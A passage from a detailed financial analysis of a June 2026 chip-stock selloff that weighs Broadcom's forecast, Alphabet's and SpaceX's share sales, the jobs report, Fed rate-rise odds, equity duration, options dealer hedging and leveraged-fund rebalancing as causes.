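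*Why ROM Holders Watched $10,000 Evaporate to $8,655* (Smith, 2026) gives the prices at the start and end of the week. The drop from $479.23 to $386 is 19.5%, and the drop from $447 to $386 is 13.6%. The two daily losses add up to more than 19.5% because Friday's percentage applies to a lower starting price.

News reports on Thursday put the loss in market value at more than $300 billion, based on a fall of over 14% during the day. At the close, the loss was closer to $285 billion.

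It is hard to blame Broadcom's forecast for most of Friday's losses elsewhere, because investors already had the forecast, the call and analysts' reactions throughout Thursday's session. The chip index fell only 2.2% that day, then more than four times as much on Friday, when Broadcom published nothing new. *Tech stocks lead market bloodbath* (Ma, 2026) described a selloff that Broadcom started and the jobs report intensified. The Chinese business publication Caixin was more cautious, writing that the trigger for the week's reversal in chip shares was "not entirely clear" (in translation). Broadcom's results may have made investors more willing to sell, but that would not mean they revealed a slowdown in AI spending.

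The largest buyers had not announced one either. Reuters reported that big technology companies were on course to spend more than $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, up from around $400 billion in 2025. It was less clear how they would fund it.

### Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX look for money

Technology companies had long paid for their investments mostly out of their own cash. On June 1, Alphabet (2026) announced that it would sell $80 billion of new shares and related securities:

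- $15 billion of ordinary shares, sold to the public through banks
- $15 billion of preferred securities, which convert into ordinary shares in about three years
- $10 billion of ordinary shares, sold privately to the investment company Berkshire Hathaway
- $40 billion of ordinary shares, to be sold gradually on the market, probably from the third quarter

Strong demand let Alphabet enlarge the sale to $84.75 billion when it set the price, and the banks' options to buy more brought the total to $90 billion, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Upsized $90 Billion Equity Offerings* (2026). It was the largest share offering in history, ahead of the Brazilian oil company Petrobras's in 2010, according to The Next Web's *Alphabet just raised $85 billion for AI*.

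Alphabet planned to use about $30 billion of the gradual share sales to cover taxes due when employees receive stock, rather than for data centers. Morningstar's *Alphabet raises $80 billion for AI efforts* therefore argued that the relevant number for investors was $50 billion. But the other $30 billion matters somewhat too, because those sales still create new shares and leave Alphabet with cash that it would otherwise have paid to the government.

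Alphabet wanted the money because it planned $180 billion to $190 billion of capital spending in 2026, more than the $174 billion of cash its operations generated in the year to March. The planned spending was about six times what it spent in 2022, and Alphabet (2026) told investors to expect a significant increase in 2027. It had already borrowed more than $85 billion over the past year. If one of the world's most profitable companies could not quite pay for its AI plans from its own cash flow, less profitable ones would depend even more on lenders and shareholders.

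On June 5 the Financial Times reported that Meta was considering a share sale worth tens of billions of dollars. *Meta weighs big equity raising to finance AI infrastructure, FT reports* (Varghese, 2026) said that Meta's talks had intensified after Alphabet's success. But according to Parameter, Meta had hired no banks, might never issue the shares, and dismissed the report as "pure speculation". Meta planned to spend $125 billion to $145 billion in 2026, around twice its 2025 total, and had suspended share buybacks.

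SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, was about to sell shares to the public for the first time, at a valuation of $1.75 trillion. It had signed deals to supply AI computing power to Google and Anthropic. In its report on the chip rout, Reuters cited the coming sale as a sign of how expensive technology shares had become.

### Dilution

New shares could have hurt the market by diluting profit per share. Suppose a company has 100 shares worth $10 each and earns $50 a year, or 50 cents a share. If it sells 10 new shares for $100, the $50 is spread over 110 shares, and profit per share falls to about 45 cents until the $100 earns something.

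But existing shareholders have not necessarily lost anything. The company now has an extra $100 in cash, so its 110 shares should still be worth $10 each. Existing shareholders lose if the new shares sell for too little or the company invests the money badly. Fear of dilution in an AI company is therefore largely a fear that its data centers won't earn enough.

Alphabet's shares fell roughly 4% after its announcement, according to the investing site Rallies. The company was worth roughly $4 trillion, so the fall erased about $160 billion, well above the amount it was raising. Investors must therefore have been worried about more than the number of new shares. Meta was down 6.6% after the Financial Times report and closed 5.5% lower. Alphabet, a comparable company that had already completed most of its fundraising, fell only about 1% that day. The difference of more than four percentage points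 is a fair rough estimate of how much the report lowered Meta's share price.

This does not explain the fall in chip shares. Nvidia, Micron and Marvell were not selling stock, and a customer that raises money for data centers can buy more chips. Investors drew that conclusion on June 2, when chip shares rallied on Alphabet's plan to sell stock. The Meta report could have hurt chipmakers three days later only if investors had changed their minds and taken share sales as a sign that chip buyers were spending more on AI than they could afford. Some may have done so, but Alphabet's sale had just attracted more orders than it could fill.

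### Selling old shares to buy new ones

A large share sale can also lower other stocks' prices without changing anyone's opinion of AI, because many investors raise cash for the new shares by selling shares they already own. Chip stocks were an obvious choice to sell after a year of large gains.

SpaceX hoped to raise $75 billion, and Goldman Sachs expected US companies to raise about $225 billion from share sales during 2026, Rallies reported. SpaceX was selling only about 4% of itself, so buyers needed to find $75 billion rather than the full $1.75 trillion valuation. Investors had ordered about twice as many SpaceX shares as were on offer, according to Reuters.

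The timing of Alphabet's sale doesn't fit well with Friday's selling. Buyers had to pay for the ordinary shares by June 4 and for the preferred securities by June 5. US share trades take one business day to settle, so anyone who sold chip stocks on Friday would have received the cash too late to pay for either. SpaceX's sale fits better because it was due the following week.

The main evidence that investors sold chip stocks to pay for SpaceX shares is that the dates are close. Reuters gave no figures for such sales. Investors who needed cash could have sold any large, easily traded stock, yet Apple and Alphabet each fell only about 1% on Friday while Micron fell 13%. Sales to fund SpaceX purchases may have added to the pressure on chip stocks, but nobody has shown that they were large.

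### The Nvidia export loophole

US export rules for chips were also in the news that week. The rules barred Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's most advanced processors, called Blackwell, without a license. For about a year, however, Chinese companies could buy them through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, according to The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole*. New guidance from the Commerce Department applied the license requirement to any company headquartered in China, including its subsidiaries abroad. Trump administration officials feared that Chinese companies had already used the gap to buy servers containing the chips, according to The Next Web's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*.

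An automated news digest, *AI Chip Earnings Alerts* (2026), linked a 5.9% afternoon fall in Nvidia's shares to the department's guidance closing the loophole. Closing it could reduce Nvidia's sales, but the department had posted the guidance on Sunday, May 31, and Michael West Media's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip sales to Chinese firms* (2026) reported it the next day. The digest's explanation would require investors to have ignored the guidance for most of a week, during which chip shares rose to a record on Wednesday, June 3.

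Nvidia also fell less on June 5 than nearly all the other big chipmakers, including Intel and Micron, although it makes the chips that the export guidance covered. The export rules therefore had little or nothing to do with the rout.

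## The jobs report and the fear of a rate rise

The May jobs report was the main economic news on the morning of June 5. The Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles it each month from a survey of employers, which gives the number of jobs, and a survey of households, which gives the unemployment rate. Shareholders watch it largely because it can affect the Federal Reserve's decisions on interest rates. The Fed has to pursue both stable prices and maximum employment, so if employers are cutting jobs, it has a reason to lower rates even when inflation is high. Strong hiring removes that reason and leaves the Fed freer to raise rates.

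### What the report contained

Employers added 172,000 jobs in May, far more than economists had expected. The average forecast was 80,000 in a Dow Jones survey (Chetia, 2026, *Odds of a Fed Hike This Year Jump on Prediction Markets*) and 85,000 in a Reuters poll (Chavez-Dreyfuss, 2026, *US rate futures lift rate hike odds in December*). MNI's *US TSYS* (2026) gave 88,000.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) also raised its count for March from 185,000 to 214,000 and its count for April from 115,000 to 179,000. These revisions added 93,000 jobs, slightly more than the 87,000 by which May's figure beat the Reuters forecast. Investors therefore learned of about 180,000 more jobs than they had expected.

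Other parts of the report were weaker. Unemployment stayed at 4.3%, but the share of unemployed people who had been out of work for at least 27 weeks rose from 25.3% to 27.5%. Average hourly pay was 3.4% higher than a year earlier, compared with 3.6% in April, according to *Bond Market Update* (2026). With inflation at 3.8%, the average hour's pay bought less than it had a year before.

Health care, leisure and hospitality, and local government added about 160,000 of the 172,000 jobs, while finance lost 22,000, according to Mortgage Professional America's *Resilient hiring data and stubborn inflation push rate jump odds above 60%* (2026). Newsquawk's *TREASURY WRAP* (2026) raises the possibility that some of the 70,000 new leisure and hospitality jobs were temporary hiring for the soccer World Cup. Without any of those 70,000, the total would have been 102,000, still above the forecasts.

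A month later, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) cut the May figure to 129,000 and the April figure to 148,000. Hiring in May had beaten the forecasts, but by only about half as much as investors believed on June 5.

### How far Treasury yields rose

Treasury yields jumped at 8:30. The biggest increase was in the two-year yield, which ended at its highest level since February 2025.

| Treasury maturity | Yield on June 5 | Change in basis points |
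|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4.162% | +11.7 |
| 5 years | 4.281% | +9.5 |
| 10 years | 4.542% | +6.7 |
| 30 years | 5.008% | +3.0 |

These are Newsquawk's settlement figures. Other reports differ slightly because they took prices at different times. Ma, for example, put the ten-year yield at 4.532%, up 5.5 basis points. Oil fell that day, so the rise in yields was clearly due to the jobs report rather than energy prices, which had driven yields for much of the spring.

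The pattern across maturities shows that bond investors now expected a higher policy rate soon but had barely changed their view of the distant future. The two-year yield mostly follows the Fed, while the 30-year yield also reflects growth, inflation and interest rates in the 2030s and beyond.

Bonds and chip stocks also fell at different times. Treasuries fell mostly in early trading, and the 30-year bond then recovered about half of its morning loss, according to *Bond Market Update*. More than two-fifths of the chip index's loss came after 11:25 a.m., when long-term yields were no longer rising, so that part of the decline needs another explanation.

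### How traders' bets become odds

Reported odds of a rate rise in 2026 seemed to conflict. Culp and Singh gave 42.7% for the Fed's December meeting, while Troise and Veiga gave "better than 60%" by the end of the year. *Nasdaq tumbles 4% as blowout jobs report stokes rate-hike fears* (Moon, 2026) put the odds at 70%. *The AI trade's worst day in a year became a buying opportunity* (Roytburg, 2026) cited Oxford Economics' view that traders had moved to "fully price" a quarter-point rise.

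All of these figures are calculated from the prices of federal funds futures. The federal funds rate is what banks charge each other for overnight loans. The Fed sets a target range for it, which was 3.50% to 3.75% in June. Each futures contract pays according to the average rate in a particular month, and its price is 100 minus the rate that traders expect. A price of 96.38 implies a rate of 3.62%, which was the actual rate that week.

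CME Group, which runs the exchange where these contracts trade, publishes the odds through a tool called FedWatch. The tool assumes that the Fed moves only in steps of 25 basis points, so

chance of a rise at a meeting = (expected rate after it − expected rate before it) ÷ 0.25.

If traders expect a rate of 3.80% before a meeting and 3.91% after it, the chance of a rise is 0.11 ÷ 0.25, or 44%. MNI listed how much of an increase traders had priced in by each meeting, and the formula turns those amounts into odds:

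| Fed meeting | Total rise expected on Thursday (basis points) | Total rise expected on Friday (basis points) | Chance of a rise at that meeting, on Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 0.4 | 0.8 | 3% |
| July | 2.6 | 3.5 | 11% |
| September | 7.6 | 11.0 | 30% |
| October | 10.1 | 16.5 | 22% |
| December | 17.3 | 27.6 | 44% |

FedWatch's usual method treats the meetings as independent events when calculating the chance of at least one rise by December. The chance of no rise at any meeting is 97% × 89% × 70% × 78% × 56%, or about 26%, which leaves 74% for at least one. That 74% consists of about 44% for exactly one rise and 30% for two or more.

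These results explain most of the disagreement:

- The 42.7% is close to the chance of exactly one rise by December. It is equally close to the chance of a rise at the December meeting itself, so either could be what Culp and Singh reported.
- The figures between 60% and 70% are the chance of at least one rise. They are a little below 74% probably because journalists took them earlier in the day. Chavez-Dreyfuss, for example, had 68.4% at about 9:30 a.m.
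- "Fully priced" comes from dividing the total expected rise by 25 basis points, without calculating separate odds for each meeting. On Friday that gave 27.6 ÷ 25, or 110%. Mortgage Professional America's figure of more than 98% must come from the same method.

The last method is the "aggregated" view in CME Group's *The CME FedWatch Tool Aggregated Enhancement Explained*. In its example, traders see a 50% chance of a rise at each of two meetings. The total expected rise is 25 basis points, so one rise is "fully priced". But there is still a 25% chance (50% × 50%) that neither meeting brings a rise, because "fully priced" describes the average outcome.

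The chance of at least one rise, measured the same way on both days, was about 54% on Thursday, by the calculation above, and 74% on Friday, after the jobs report raised it. Traders therefore already thought a rise more likely than not before the report. They had also fully priced one in for March 2027, according to Gulf Times (2026), so the report brought the expected date forward by about three months.

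Even these odds may have been too high. Futures prices can include a term premium, the extra return investors want for the risk that rates will move against them. The manager of the Fed's market operations raised this point at the June meeting, according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026). The typical respondent to the Fed's survey of market participants still expected no rate change until spring 2027, and then a cut. On the prediction market Kalshi, where people bet directly on events, the odds of a rise in 2026 were only 52% on June 5.

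### Why higher rates lower share prices

A share is worth what its owner will eventually receive from it, with later payments counting for less. The discount rate measures how much less. At a discount rate of 8%, $100 due in one year is worth $92.59 today, and $100 due in 20 years is worth $21.45. If the rate rises to 9%, the first payment loses 0.9% of its value and the second loses 17%. Higher rates therefore reduce the value of shares most for companies whose profits are far in the future.

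A simple model puts a number on this. Suppose that a company will pay its shareholders an amount D next year, that the payout then grows at a rate g every year, and that investors discount it at a rate r. The share price is the sum of all the discounted payouts:

price = D/(1 + r) + D(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + D(1 + g)²/(1 + r)³ + …

Each term equals the previous one multiplied by (1 + g)/(1 + r). As long as r is greater than g, the terms shrink and the sum is

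price = D/(r − g).

When r rises slightly, the price changes at the rate −D/(r − g)². Dividing this by the price gives the proportional change, −1/(r − g). The share's sensitivity to the discount rate, called its equity duration, is therefore

equity duration = 1/(r − g).

With a discount rate of 8% and growth of 5%, the duration is 1/0.03, or about 33. The price falls by roughly 33 times any small increase in the discount rate. If the discount rate rose by the same 5.5 basis points as the ten-year yield in Ma's report, the fall would be

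33 × 0.055% = 1.8%.

For a slower company, with growth of 2%, the duration is 17 and the fall is 0.9%.

The chip index fell 10.3%. For a rise of 5.5 basis points to cause that by itself, the duration would have to be 10.3 ÷ 0.055, or about 187. The discount rate would then exceed the growth rate of payouts by only about half a percentage point, so with a discount rate of 8%, payouts would have to grow by about 7.5% a year forever. No company can do that, because it would eventually outgrow the whole economy.

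Changing the assumptions does not raise the estimated loss much. A company that pays nothing for ten years and then raises its payouts by 5% a year has a duration of about 43 and would lose 2.3% of its value. Newsquawk reported a larger increase in the ten-year yield, 6.7 basis points, which implies a loss of 2.2% at a duration of 33. The 30-year yield is arguably a better match for profits decades away, but it rose only 3 basis points, which implies a loss of 1%.

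The model can be checked against Broadcom, whose shares cost about 26 times expected profit after Thursday's fall. Duration in this model equals the price divided by next year's payout, so it would be 26 if Broadcom paid out all its profit and 52 if it paid out half. A rise of 5.5 basis points would lower the shares by 1.4% to 2.9%, but they fell 7.9% on Friday.

### What the estimate leaves out

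The discount rate for shares is the yield on safe government debt plus an equity risk premium, the extra return investors demand for the risk of owning shares. The estimate changes only the yield. If the jobs report made investors more nervous about what the Fed would do, it could have raised the premium too, lowering share prices by more than 1.8%.

The premium had plenty of room to rise. Fed staff estimate it by comparing expected profits per dollar of share price with long-term interest rates. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for July report that staff found it had been lower in recent history only during the dot-com bubble.

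Expected growth can change as well. In the first example, r − g was 3 percentage points. For the price to fall 10.3%, that gap would have to widen by about 34 basis points. The rise in Treasury yields accounted for 5.5 of these, so the other 29 would have to come from a higher risk premium or lower expected growth. A small change of opinion would be enough, such as investors cutting the expected growth of chipmakers' payouts from 5% to 4.7% a year.

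By this calculation, the rise in yields would explain less than a fifth of the fall in chip stocks, so it can't have been the sole cause. The calculation doesn't measure how much the jobs report contributed by making investors more cautious.

Other share prices that day also suggest that rates had a limited effect. Shares in utilities and real estate companies usually fall when yields jump, because the companies borrow heavily and investors often buy the shares for their steady dividends, as an alternative to bonds. Yet both groups rose. Roytburg attributed the gap between the Nasdaq composite's 4.2% loss and the Dow's 1.4% loss to interest rates affecting technology shares more. If the Nasdaq composite had a duration of 33 and the Dow a duration of 17, that difference would explain only about 0.9 points of the 2.8-point gap.

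The spring rally is even harder to reconcile with an explanation based mostly on rates. The ten-year yield rose by about 17 basis points between the end of March and June 4. At a duration of 33, that should have lowered chip shares by more than 5%, but they nearly doubled.

### More expensive loans for data centers

Higher rates could also hurt chipmakers by raising their customers' costs. Axios noted that the jump in yields would make it more expensive for AI companies to keep up their spending. Moon reported that Seo Sang-young, an analyst at the Korean brokerage Mirae Asset Securities, saw growing concern about hyperscalers that had borrowed to build data centers. If the hyperscalers cut back, chipmakers would lose sales.

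For the largest companies, Friday's increase of 5.5 basis points was too small to matter. On the $85 billion Alphabet had borrowed over the past year, it would have added $47 million a year in interest, a tiny part of the company's cash from operations. Even if the big technology companies had borrowed the entire $700 billion they were expected to spend in 2026, the extra interest would have been $385 million a year. A full quarter-point increase would have cost them $1.75 billion a year.

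The accounting firm EY's *FOMC Meeting, September 15-16* (2026) similarly called AI investment "largely insensitive to interest rates" and predicted that rate rises would do little to slow it, beyond increasing the risk of a stock market correction.

Borrowers with weaker finances were more exposed. Companies with low credit ratings were selling more bonds to pay for AI projects, according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for April, and AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI relied on outside investors. For these companies, lenders' willingness to keep lending mattered more than a few basis points on Treasury debt. Lenders did become more demanding that summer. By late July, hyperscalers' credit spreads (the extra yield that investors require over government bonds) had widened further relative to those of other companies with good credit ratings.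 But the spreads widened over several weeks, so they are poor evidence of what moved chip shares on June 5.

### AI spending as a cause of inflation

Some Fed officials thought the AI boom was itself raising prices. A data center needs chips, steel, electricity and skilled workers. If technology companies' demand for these outpaces supply, prices rise for everyone. AI may later lower costs by making the economy more productive, but the spending comes first.

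This concern already appeared in the April minutes, the latest the Fed had published by June 5. Several officials expected heavy AI investment to raise costs in a range of industries. According to Axios, some officials saw clearer evidence of AI adding to demand for labor and equipment than of AI raising productivity widely.

The view became more common at the June meeting. According to the Federal Reserve's minutes, Fed staff now listed the AI buildout among the causes of high inflation, along with tariffs and the Iran war. Many officials expected demand for AI infrastructure to keep pushing up the prices of electricity and technology products. One large group on the committee worried about continuing price pressure from AI, while another expected falling energy prices to bring inflation down, according to Axios' *Fed saw "upside risks" to inflation, disagreed on rate path* (2026).

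Officials still disagreed in July about how widely AI investment was raising prices. Several thought it had so far affected only a few kinds of goods, while several others thought it was already raising prices more broadly or soon would. There was evidence for both views. Chips, steel, smartphones and computer equipment had become more expensive, and wages had risen notably for electricians, machinists and engineers in businesses connected to the buildout. But wage growth across the economy remained moderate.

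If the worried officials were right, good news about AI demand could also hurt chip shares. Larger orders would raise chipmakers' profits, but they would add to inflation and make the Fed more likely to raise rates. Higher rates could therefore limit a long AI boom. They are a weaker explanation for the sudden fall on June 5, because the jobs report contained little new information about AI spending and Broadcom's forecast had, if anything, suggested slightly less of it.

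### Christopher Hodge's case against a rate rise

Christopher Hodge, chief US economist at the investment bank Natixis CIB Americas, thought traders had read too much into the jobs report. In a note that Ma quoted, he said the bar for raising rates was still high, because pay was growing slowly, productivity was strong and people still expected inflation to come down over time. He argued that a thriving, tightening labor market would justify rate rises, but described the US labor market as "stable, but not hot".

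His argument depends on the link between pay and prices. If wages rise 3.4% in a year and workers produce 1.4% more per hour, the labor cost of each product rises only about 2%. Companies can cover that increase by raising prices 2%, which is the Fed's target. By this reasoning, 172,000 new jobs are inflationary only if they push wages up faster, and wage growth had just slowed.

Many Fed officials agreed with him about wages. At the June meeting, they said that the labor market was not currently a source of inflation, or that wage growth was consistent with inflation moving toward 2%. The later downward revision of the May jobs figure also supported his view.

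But the Fed could raise rates without blaming workers for inflation, which had other causes. The jobs report mattered because it suggested the economy could withstand higher rates. Abbas Keshvani, a strategist at the Canadian bank RBC, said a resilient labor market "makes it easier for a central bank to defend tighter policy", Gulf Times reported. Hodge responded well to the claim that the labor market required a rate rise, but less well to this argument that it made one easier to justify.

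According to Chavez-Dreyfuss, analysts also objected that raising US rates would not lower the world price of oil. President Trump opposed a rise too, saying in an interview broadcast on June 7 that it would "kill success", though he added that Warsh should "do whatever he wants".

### What the Fed did from June to December

The Fed kept its rate unchanged in June and July and raised it in September.

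| 2026 meeting | Decision | Target range | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 16–17 | No change | 3.50%–3.75% | 12–0 |
| July 28–29 | No change | 3.50%–3.75% | 9–3 |
| September 15–16 | Rise of 25 basis points | 3.75%–4.00% | 12–0 |
| October 28 | No change | 3.75%–4.00% | 10–2 |

Traders' fear of a rate rise had eased before the June meeting. A preliminary agreement between the United States and Iran had lowered expected oil prices, and futures pointed to a first rise only in mid-2027. *US Fed holds rates steady at Warsh's first meeting* (Durán, 2026) reports that the committee dropped wording that had suggested its next move would be a cut, and that nine of the 18 officials who submitted forecasts now expected a rise in 2026, which none had expected in March. The meeting revived traders' fear, and they again fully priced in a rise by the end of the year.

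In July, Beth Hammack, Neel Kashkari and Lorie Logan voted for an immediate quarter-point rise, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). The rest of the committee joined them in September, when the Fed raised rates for the first time since 2023. Warsh gave three reasons: a strengthening economy, inflation above the target and geopolitical "hot spots". He also said the labor market was at full employment, so he did not share Hodge's view that it gave no reason for a rise. EY's economists doubted that higher rates were the best remedy for inflation that came mostly from supply problems and AI investment.

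The October decision was closer than the vote suggests. Warsh called the discussion a "heck of a family fight", according to Schwab Asset Management's *Divided Fed Chooses Patience, Leaves Rates Unchanged*. Hammack and Lisa Cook wanted another rise, and consumer prices were 3.7% higher in September than a year earlier. But employers had added only 29,000 jobs that month, and the ten-year Treasury yield had reached about 5%, which was already making loans more expensive without the Fed acting.

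Hiring then recovered. Employers added 165,000 jobs in October and unemployment was 4.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). By November 19, during another stock sell-off, traders saw a quarter-point rate rise in December as nearly certain, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as Anthropic debut fails to lift AI trade* (2026). Almost all officials at the Fed's October meeting had thought such a rise would probably be appropriate. Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, warned that data center construction could overheat the economy, and Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, said the AI buildout was adding to inflation.

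On the day of the chip rout, traders expected the Fed to raise rates by a total of about 28 basis points by the end of its last meeting of the year, on December 8 and 9. As of December 5, the Fed had raised rates by 25 basis points, in September, and a second rise at the December meeting would bring the total to 50.

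## Crowded positions, options and leveraged funds

Forced selling may account for part of the June 5 fall in chip shares that Broadcom's forecast and the rise in Treasury yields do not explain. When prices fall, some investors may have to sell regardless of what they think of the companies, and their sales push prices lower again. Hedge funds may have to sell to limit their losses, options dealers to offset their own risk, and leveraged funds to deliver the multiple of daily returns they promise.

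### Crowded hedge funds

A position is crowded when many investors hold the same shares for the same reason. Hedge funds, which are lightly regulated funds for large investors, often borrow to buy the market's winners and usually limit how much they can lose on a bad day. Suppose a fund sets that limit at $10 million. If chip shares fall 5% on a typical bad day, the fund can hold $200 million of them. If the typical fall grows to 10%, it can hold only $100 million and has to sell the other half. When many funds with similar holdings sell together, prices drop further and more funds reach their limits.

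This had already happened in another market that year. The Bank for International Settlements' *Markets recalibrate amid shifting currents* (2026) partly attributed the abrupt end of the gold and silver rally in late January to investors unwinding leveraged positions.

Hedge funds owned a lot of chip shares but had been selling them for weeks before the rout. In late June, memory and semiconductor companies made up more than 10% of the funds' long exposure, the value of the shares they own, according to the investment publication Funds Society. Goldman Sachs's prime brokerage lends to hedge funds and handles their trades. In the month to late May, its clients sold more chip and chip-equipment shares, net of purchases, than shares in any other part of the US market, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026).

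Goldman Sachs' *How Hedge Funds Are Trading Semiconductor Stocks* (2026) described the sales as profit-taking by clients who still believed in AI. They had also increased their bets against stock indexes and exchange-traded funds to a 10-year high to protect themselves from a general fall. The Next Web's *Hedge funds sold chip stocks for a fourth week* reported later Goldman data showing that hedge funds had sold chip stocks for a fourth straight week, while their overall positioning was still near a five-year high.

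Funds that had already sold some of their chip shares had fewer left to sell on June 5. But a fund that owns chip shares and bets against the index can reduce its risk by selling those shares and buying back the index. If many funds did so at once, chip shares would fall much more than the rest of the market, as they did that Friday. Investors selling because they had become less optimistic about AI would have caused the same pattern. Goldman's May figures cannot distinguish between these explanations because they cover the weeks before the fall.

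The exchange operator Cboe was more confident. Its *Week of 6/8/2026* (2026) called the selloff mostly a "positioning-driven unwind at the sector level" and noted that six of the S&P 500's 11 sectors had risen over the week. Those gains are good evidence that investors weren't fleeing shares in general, but they do little to show that crowding caused the selloff, because a change of opinion about AI would have hit the same sector.

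The heavy losses in Marvell and Micron, two of the year's biggest winners, are more consistent with crowding, but Micron's loss has another possible explanation. Williams (2026), in *The 2x Micron ETF (MUU) Shed 26.65% in One Day*, pointed out that memory is the most cyclical part of the chip industry, so any doubt about demand should hurt Micron more than Nvidia.

Individual investors can also be forced to sell, especially if they've borrowed from their brokers. Williams saw "the shape of a forced unwind" in posts on the Reddit forum wallstreetbets. The most popular post came from a trader who had made more than a million dollars before the position collapsed. But *USD Implodes 17% And June 8th Could Be Worse* (Smith, 2026) reports that Reddit users had turned bullish on Broadcom again by Saturday morning. Forum posts are weak evidence about selling on this scale.

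### Calls, puts, delta and gamma

A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike price, until a set date. A put option gives the right to sell at the strike price. With a strike price of $100, a call is worth at least $10 when the share trades at $110, and a put is worth at least $10 when the share trades at $90.

Investors buy many of their options from dealers, who earn money from the gap between their buying and selling prices. Dealers generally don't want to bet on the direction of the share price, so they hold or short-sell shares to cancel out the risk of their options. (To short-sell is to sell borrowed shares, which pays off if the price falls.)

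The size of this hedge depends on the option's delta, the change in its value when the share price rises by $1. A call with a strike near the current share price has a delta of about 0.5, so it gains about 50 cents. The matching put has a delta of about −0.5. Delta itself changes as the share price moves, and gamma measures how much it changes for each $1. If V is the option's value and S is the share price, then

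delta = ∂V/∂S and gamma = ∂²V/∂S².

Suppose a dealer sells a call on 100 shares when the share price is $100, the delta is 0.50 and the gamma is 0.05. The dealer would lose about $50 on the call if the price rose by $1, so it buys 50 shares as a hedge. If the price then falls to $98, the delta drops by 2 × 0.05 = 0.10, to 0.40. The dealer now needs only 40 shares and sells the other ten.

Selling a put has the same result. The dealer starts by short-selling 50 shares. When the price falls to $98, the put's delta goes from −0.50 to −0.60, and the dealer has to short-sell ten more.

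Traders say that a dealer who has sold options has negative gamma, and that one who has bought them has positive gamma. For small price moves,

shares to buy = −(dealer's gamma) × (change in share price).

The dealer in the example has a gamma of −5, which is −0.05 for each of 100 shares. If the stock falls $2, the hedge changes by −(−5) × (−2) = −10 shares, so the dealer sells ten. With a gamma of +5, the dealer would buy ten instead. Dealer hedging therefore makes price moves larger when dealers have negative gamma and smaller when they have positive gamma.

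### How much selling came from dealers

Before June 5, investors had bought few puts relative to calls. SpotGamma reported that option prices on SMH, a large chip-stock exchange-traded fund, showed unusually strong demand for calls on the morning of June 5. SpotGamma sells analysis of dealer hedging to traders, so it has a commercial interest in presenting that hedging as important.

By its estimate, dealers had a lot of positive gamma at $610, just above where SMH opened. The fund closed near $570, down 9.2% for the day and close to the price where dealers' estimated negative gamma was greatest. If the estimate is right, dealers' hedging would have slowed the fall in the morning and made it worse later.

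SpotGamma also estimated the day's hedging pressure on S&P 500 shares at −$8 billion, the largest reading in 30 days. This figure adds up the deltas of the options investors trade during the day. When an investor sells a call back to a dealer, the dealer no longer needs the shares it held as a hedge, and when an investor buys a put, the dealer has a reason to short-sell. SpotGamma recorded heavy call selling on Friday and a fair amount of put buying.

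Cboe's figures support the second point. Puts made up 27% of the option positions that individual investors opened in the largest technology stocks on Friday, up from 15% a week earlier.

Only part of the $8 billion was forced selling. When an investor chooses to sell a call or buy a put, the dealer hedges by selling stock, so that first sale results from the investor's decision. Only the further sales that dealers make as the price drops are automatic. More than 65% of the pressure came from longer-dated options, which generally have less gamma than short-dated ones near the same strike and so lead to less automatic selling. Much of the $8 billion therefore probably began with investors who chose to reduce their risk.

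The net $8 billion of selling was also small compared with the day's trading. Williams lists 77.3 million Micron shares traded, worth around $70 billion at Friday's prices. This comparison understates the importance of the net selling, because every trade in the $70 billion had a buyer as well as a seller. But the $8 billion was spread over hundreds of companies, and it can hardly explain most of a fall that erased more than $1 trillion from chipmakers alone.

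Dealers' hedging had nonetheless become a bigger part of the market. Investors traded an average of 70.8 million option contracts a day in May, 30% more than a year earlier, according to SIFMA's *Monthly Market Metrics and Trends* (2026).

### What a leveraged fund has to sell

A leveraged fund aims to deliver two or three times the daily return of an index or a single share. To do so, it must start each day with the right exposure, meaning the value of the shares it holds directly or through contracts.

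Let the fund's assets be A, its multiple L and the day's index return r. It begins with exposure of LA. By the close:

- its exposure has become LA(1 + r)
- its assets have become A(1 + Lr)
- the exposure it needs for the next day is L × A(1 + Lr)

The fund must trade the difference between what it needs and what it has:

LA(1 + Lr) − LA(1 + r) = L(L − 1) × A × r.

When the index falls, r is negative and the fund has to sell. The table shows how a 10% fall affects three funds, each with $10 billion in assets. The last is an inverse fund, which bets against the index, so its exposure is negative.

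| Multiple | Exposure at start | Exposure after the fall | Assets after the fall | Exposure needed | Required sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $30 billion | $27 billion | $7 billion | $21 billion | $6 billion |
| 2 | $20 billion | $18 billion | $8 billion | $16 billion | $2 billion |
| −3 | −$30 billion | −$27 billion | $13 billion | −$39 billion | $12 billion |

The inverse fund has made money, so it needs a larger bet against the index and also has to sell. Its sales add to those of the fund betting on the index instead of offsetting them.

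The fund's promised return is measured from one closing price to the next, so the fund adjusts its exposure as close to 4:00 p.m. as it can. It often does this through swaps, contracts in which a bank pays it the return on the index. The banks then hedge in the closing auction, where the exchange matches buyers and sellers at a single price, according to *Measuring Longer-Horizon Leveraged ETF Performance* (2026).

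The formula assumes that nobody puts money into the fund or takes it out that day. If investors add $1 billion to a threefold fund, it has to buy $3 billion of exposure, which would offset half of a $6 billion sale.

### The funds' losses on June 5

| Fund | What it follows | Multiple | Change in fund | Change in what it follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOXL | A chip-stock index | 3 | −31% | −10.4% |
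| MUU | Micron | 2 | −26.7% | −13.3% |
| TECL | The S&P 500's technology sector | 3 | −19.9% | −6.7% |
| USD | A chip-stock index weighted differently | 2 | −16.8% | about −8.4% |

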